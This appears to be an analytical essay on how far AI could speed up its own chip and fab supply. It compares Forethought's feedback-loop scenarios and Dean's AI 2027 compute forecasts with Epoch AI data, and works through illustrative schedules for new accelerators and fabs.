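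How much AI can speed up its own hardware supply depends mainly on how long thinking can keep replacing experiments. In Lam Research's etching contest, combining an engineer with an algorithm halved the cost of the tests, but the last adjustments still needed measurements. Better simulators would reduce the cost further. Chip design is more promising because most of its experiments are simulations, and more computing power lets designers run more of them. A feedback loop in which AI improves only chip designs could therefore continue for some time, at least while designers can still find improvements on an existing node. If the loop depended on new nodes, the shortage of test wafers would limit it much earlier.

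### Factories that build more factories

The chip production loop almost automatically meets the condition for acceleration. Twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new ones, so *r* is one even without new inventions, and any improvement in the robots raises it above one. Scarce materials could push *r* below one, but Forethought points out that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. Forethought therefore gives this loop the highest odds, 80%.

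Those odds give little indication of how fast the loop would run at first. If AI and robots ran the whole industry and doubled its capacity every fab-building cycle (three to five years), capacity would grow by 15–26% a year. That is faster than TSMC's historical growth but much slower than the current growth in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

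AI chip production could grow that fast because it started as a small share of the industry and could use wafers that would otherwise have gone to phones and PCs. The production loop will matter most when few of those wafers are left to divert. For the loop to match today's growth, each cycle would have to become several times shorter, or each factory would have to support building several others at once.

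Forethought describes three scenarios. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip research accelerates on its own, and progress starts at roughly its 2020–2024 pace, then picks up as factories multiply. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold and slows before chips and factories catch up. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold, mostly within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips and building fabs.

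Only the rapid scenario avoids a long wait for hardware, and it depends on the software feedback loop, which is the least certain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that the outcome is uncertain because more capable AI speeds up software research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first. The scenario also requires that very intelligent AI can make physical work much faster.

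Forethought cites fruit flies as evidence that physics allows such fast growth, because their population, and so their number of brains, can double within days. This shows that one kind of computer can be copied quickly, but not that a fab can make chips that fast. Fruit flies build themselves from sugar and protein at room temperature, while a fab needs purified materials and machines from thousands of suppliers.

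### Forecasts of total supply

Forecasts of computing supply can be checked sooner than forecasts of feedback loops. Dean made his supply forecast in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. He measured computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

Dean expected AI chips to provide 1.35 times as much computing power per unit of area each year, and their total area to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by packaging and HBM. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 2.25-fold a year in the world's total AI computing power.

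| End of year | Dean's forecast | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million, if the trend holds |
| 2027 | 100 million | – |

The 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also says the total tripled that year. That implies about 7 million at the end of 2024 and sales of 13 million during 2025. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will add about 33 million and bring the total to roughly 50 million. Sales would then have to grow only about 1.5-fold in 2027 for the total to reach Dean's 100 million.

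The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because Dean's unit accounts for the length of the numbers a chip processes, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only 8-bit operations. The choice usually makes little difference. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could also be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Dean's 2025 forecast was therefore about as accurate as anyone can currently measure, and his 2026 forecast looks somewhat low.

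#### Right about the total, wrong about wafers

Dean's assumptions about packaging were also largely accurate. He expected TSMC's raw packaging capacity to double each year, and press and analyst estimates imply growth of nearly 90% in both 2025 and 2026. He correctly expected packaging and memory to limit output in 2025.

Dean claimed that wafers were "very unlikely" to limit production within three years, but they did so in the second year. He estimated that AI used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity in 2023, and that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% by 2027. The percentages were reasonable. Doubling 3% twice gives 12% for 2025, the share Epoch AI later found for advanced logic. But Dean treated N5 and N3 as a single pool with spare capacity, and the shortage was on N3.

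Dean expected wafers to become a limit after 2027 and to cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. The N3 shortage made wafers a limit earlier than that, but it hasn't yet caused a slowdown of that size. Growth in AI chip sales fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

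#### More chips or better chips

Newswav's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* reports that TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. If total computing grows 2.5-fold a year, computing per wafer must grow about 1.4-fold a year, close to Dean's 1.35 for better chips. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the growth would come from more wafers and one-third from more computing per wafer. This split is rough because the growth figures cover different periods.

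Google's TPUs show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. The rest of the increase in computing power came from a shift to more powerful chips.

Counting operations may understate what better chips contribute. Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents also depend on memory and on links between chips, which have improved faster than raw calculation. This favours the chip technology loop, but part of the gain requires more HBM per chip, and therefore more memory wafers.

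The fast progress in the *AI 2027* scenario comes mainly from software, and AI plays only a small role in improving hardware. Dean expected leading companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, but he raised his forecast for the average chip's efficiency by only 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100, because he thought AI companies would direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

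#### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that chipmakers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. If one training run could use a quarter of the world's chips, the central estimate would require 400 million worldwide. The total would have to grow by about 68% a year to reach that from 50 million at the end of 2026. It is now growing much faster than that, so the central estimate looks cautious, although it still assumes four more years of strong growth.

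The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a new fab takes three to five years. At that pace, fabs that companies decide on at the end of 2026 would be ready between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. The fast growth in AI chip supply since 2023 is consistent with this estimate, because AI companies got most of their additional wafers from fabs that chipmakers had already built or planned.

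Dean's forecast implies that AI data centres' power needs will grow by 33 gigawatts during 2027. Patel estimates that EUV scanners could support about six times that, or 200 gigawatts a year, by 2030. The scanners would therefore also allow faster growth, if fabs, memory makers and power companies could keep up.

### Growing by taking a larger share

A leading AI developer can grow faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years.

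In 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold while the world's tripled, so its share of the total grew about 1.5-fold. Dean had predicted that the leading company's share would grow by that much. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at 10–15% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025.

The largest AI developers can't keep expanding their computing capacity faster than the total supply grows. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers it tracks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, assuming a quarter of a year between sale and use. If the five together grew a third faster than the total, they would use all of it in a little over three years, by early 2029. They would hit practical limits before then, since recommendation systems, smaller AI companies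 and scientific users also need chips.

The limit may appear sooner in new supply. Forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at five to six gigawatts of capacity each by the end of 2026. They had an estimated 3.3 gigawatts combined a year earlier, so together they would add about 7 to 9 gigawatts. That is a third or more of the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects American data centres to add, although some of the two companies' capacity may be abroad.

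Once the leaders can't take a larger share of total supply, they can grow only as fast as that supply does. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double each year. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

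### Two schedules

How much AI can shorten a schedule depends on how much of it is work that AI can speed up. The two schedules below are for a new accelerator on an existing node and a new fab that uses an existing process. Their lengths are illustrative, chosen from the usual ranges.

| New accelerator | Months now | With design halved |
|---|---|---|
| Design up to tape-out | 24 | 12 |
| First silicon | 3 | 3 |
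| Testing and corrections | 4 | 4 |
| Production, packaging and early ramp | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **37** | **25** |

Halving the design time cuts the total by 32%. Even if design took no time, 13 months would remain, mainly for making chips and testing them on real hardware.

| New fab | Months now | With qualification halved | With construction halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and tool installation | 30 | 30 | 15 |
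| Qualification | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| First production wafers, packaging and shipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **43** | **38.5** | **28** |

Qualification is the stage of a fab project where better analysis by AI could help most, but halving it from 9 months to 4.5 would cut the total time by only 10%. Even instant qualification would leave 34 months. Halving it is also optimistic, because a single wafer takes almost 4.5 months to go through the fab.

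AI can therefore help most with the chip design schedule, but designing chips faster doesn't add wafers. If additional wafers accounted for about two-thirds of recent growth, faster design affects only the remaining third or so.

Based on the same numbers, faster building would speed up the production loop. If the industry doubled its capacity every 43-month cycle, capacity would grow by 21% a year. Halving qualification time would raise that to 24%, and halving construction time would raise it to 35%.

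### What would have to change for construction to halve

Cutting construction from 30 months to 15 would require more than better planning software. Thirty months is about the American average for the 2010s. Taiwanese builders averaged 21 months without advanced AI, so matching them would save nine months, twice what halving qualification time would save. Saving the other six months would require building faster than even experienced Taiwanese crews usually do.

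Tools are probably the hardest obstacle. Chipmakers order them 18 to 24 months ahead, which is longer than a 15-month construction period. To install the first machines in month nine, a chipmaker would have to order them 9 to 15 months before breaking ground. Otherwise, toolmakers would have to keep finished machines in stock. That would be expensive for EUV scanners, which Patel prices at $300–400 million each, and impossible while ASML sells every one it can build.

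Labour also limits how fast fabs can be built. Building a large fab in 15 months would take 12,000 to 16,000 people, twice as many as in 30 months, and many of them are specialists who are already scarce. Robots could fill the shortage only if they could do that specialist work. More workers also get in each other's way, so builders would probably have to make large sections elsewhere and join them on site.

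Installers would also still have to wait for a finished cleanroom. A chipmaker could finish and equip one part of the fab while builders complete the next, as many already do, but the first chips would then come from a small part of the planned capacity. Faster construction would not shorten permitting. If design and permits take eight months, as in the United States, the full schedule is 51 months, and halving construction time would cut it by 29%, to 36 months.

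One company might overcome these obstacles for a single fab by paying more and getting priority from every supplier, but the production loop would require the whole industry to overcome them at once. If TSMC built its nearly 20 plants in half the time, it would also need the machines for them twice as fast. Toolmakers would have to roughly double their yearly deliveries, which would probably require new factories. AI and robots would therefore have to speed up the construction of toolmakers' and suppliers' factories before they could halve construction time for fabs in general.
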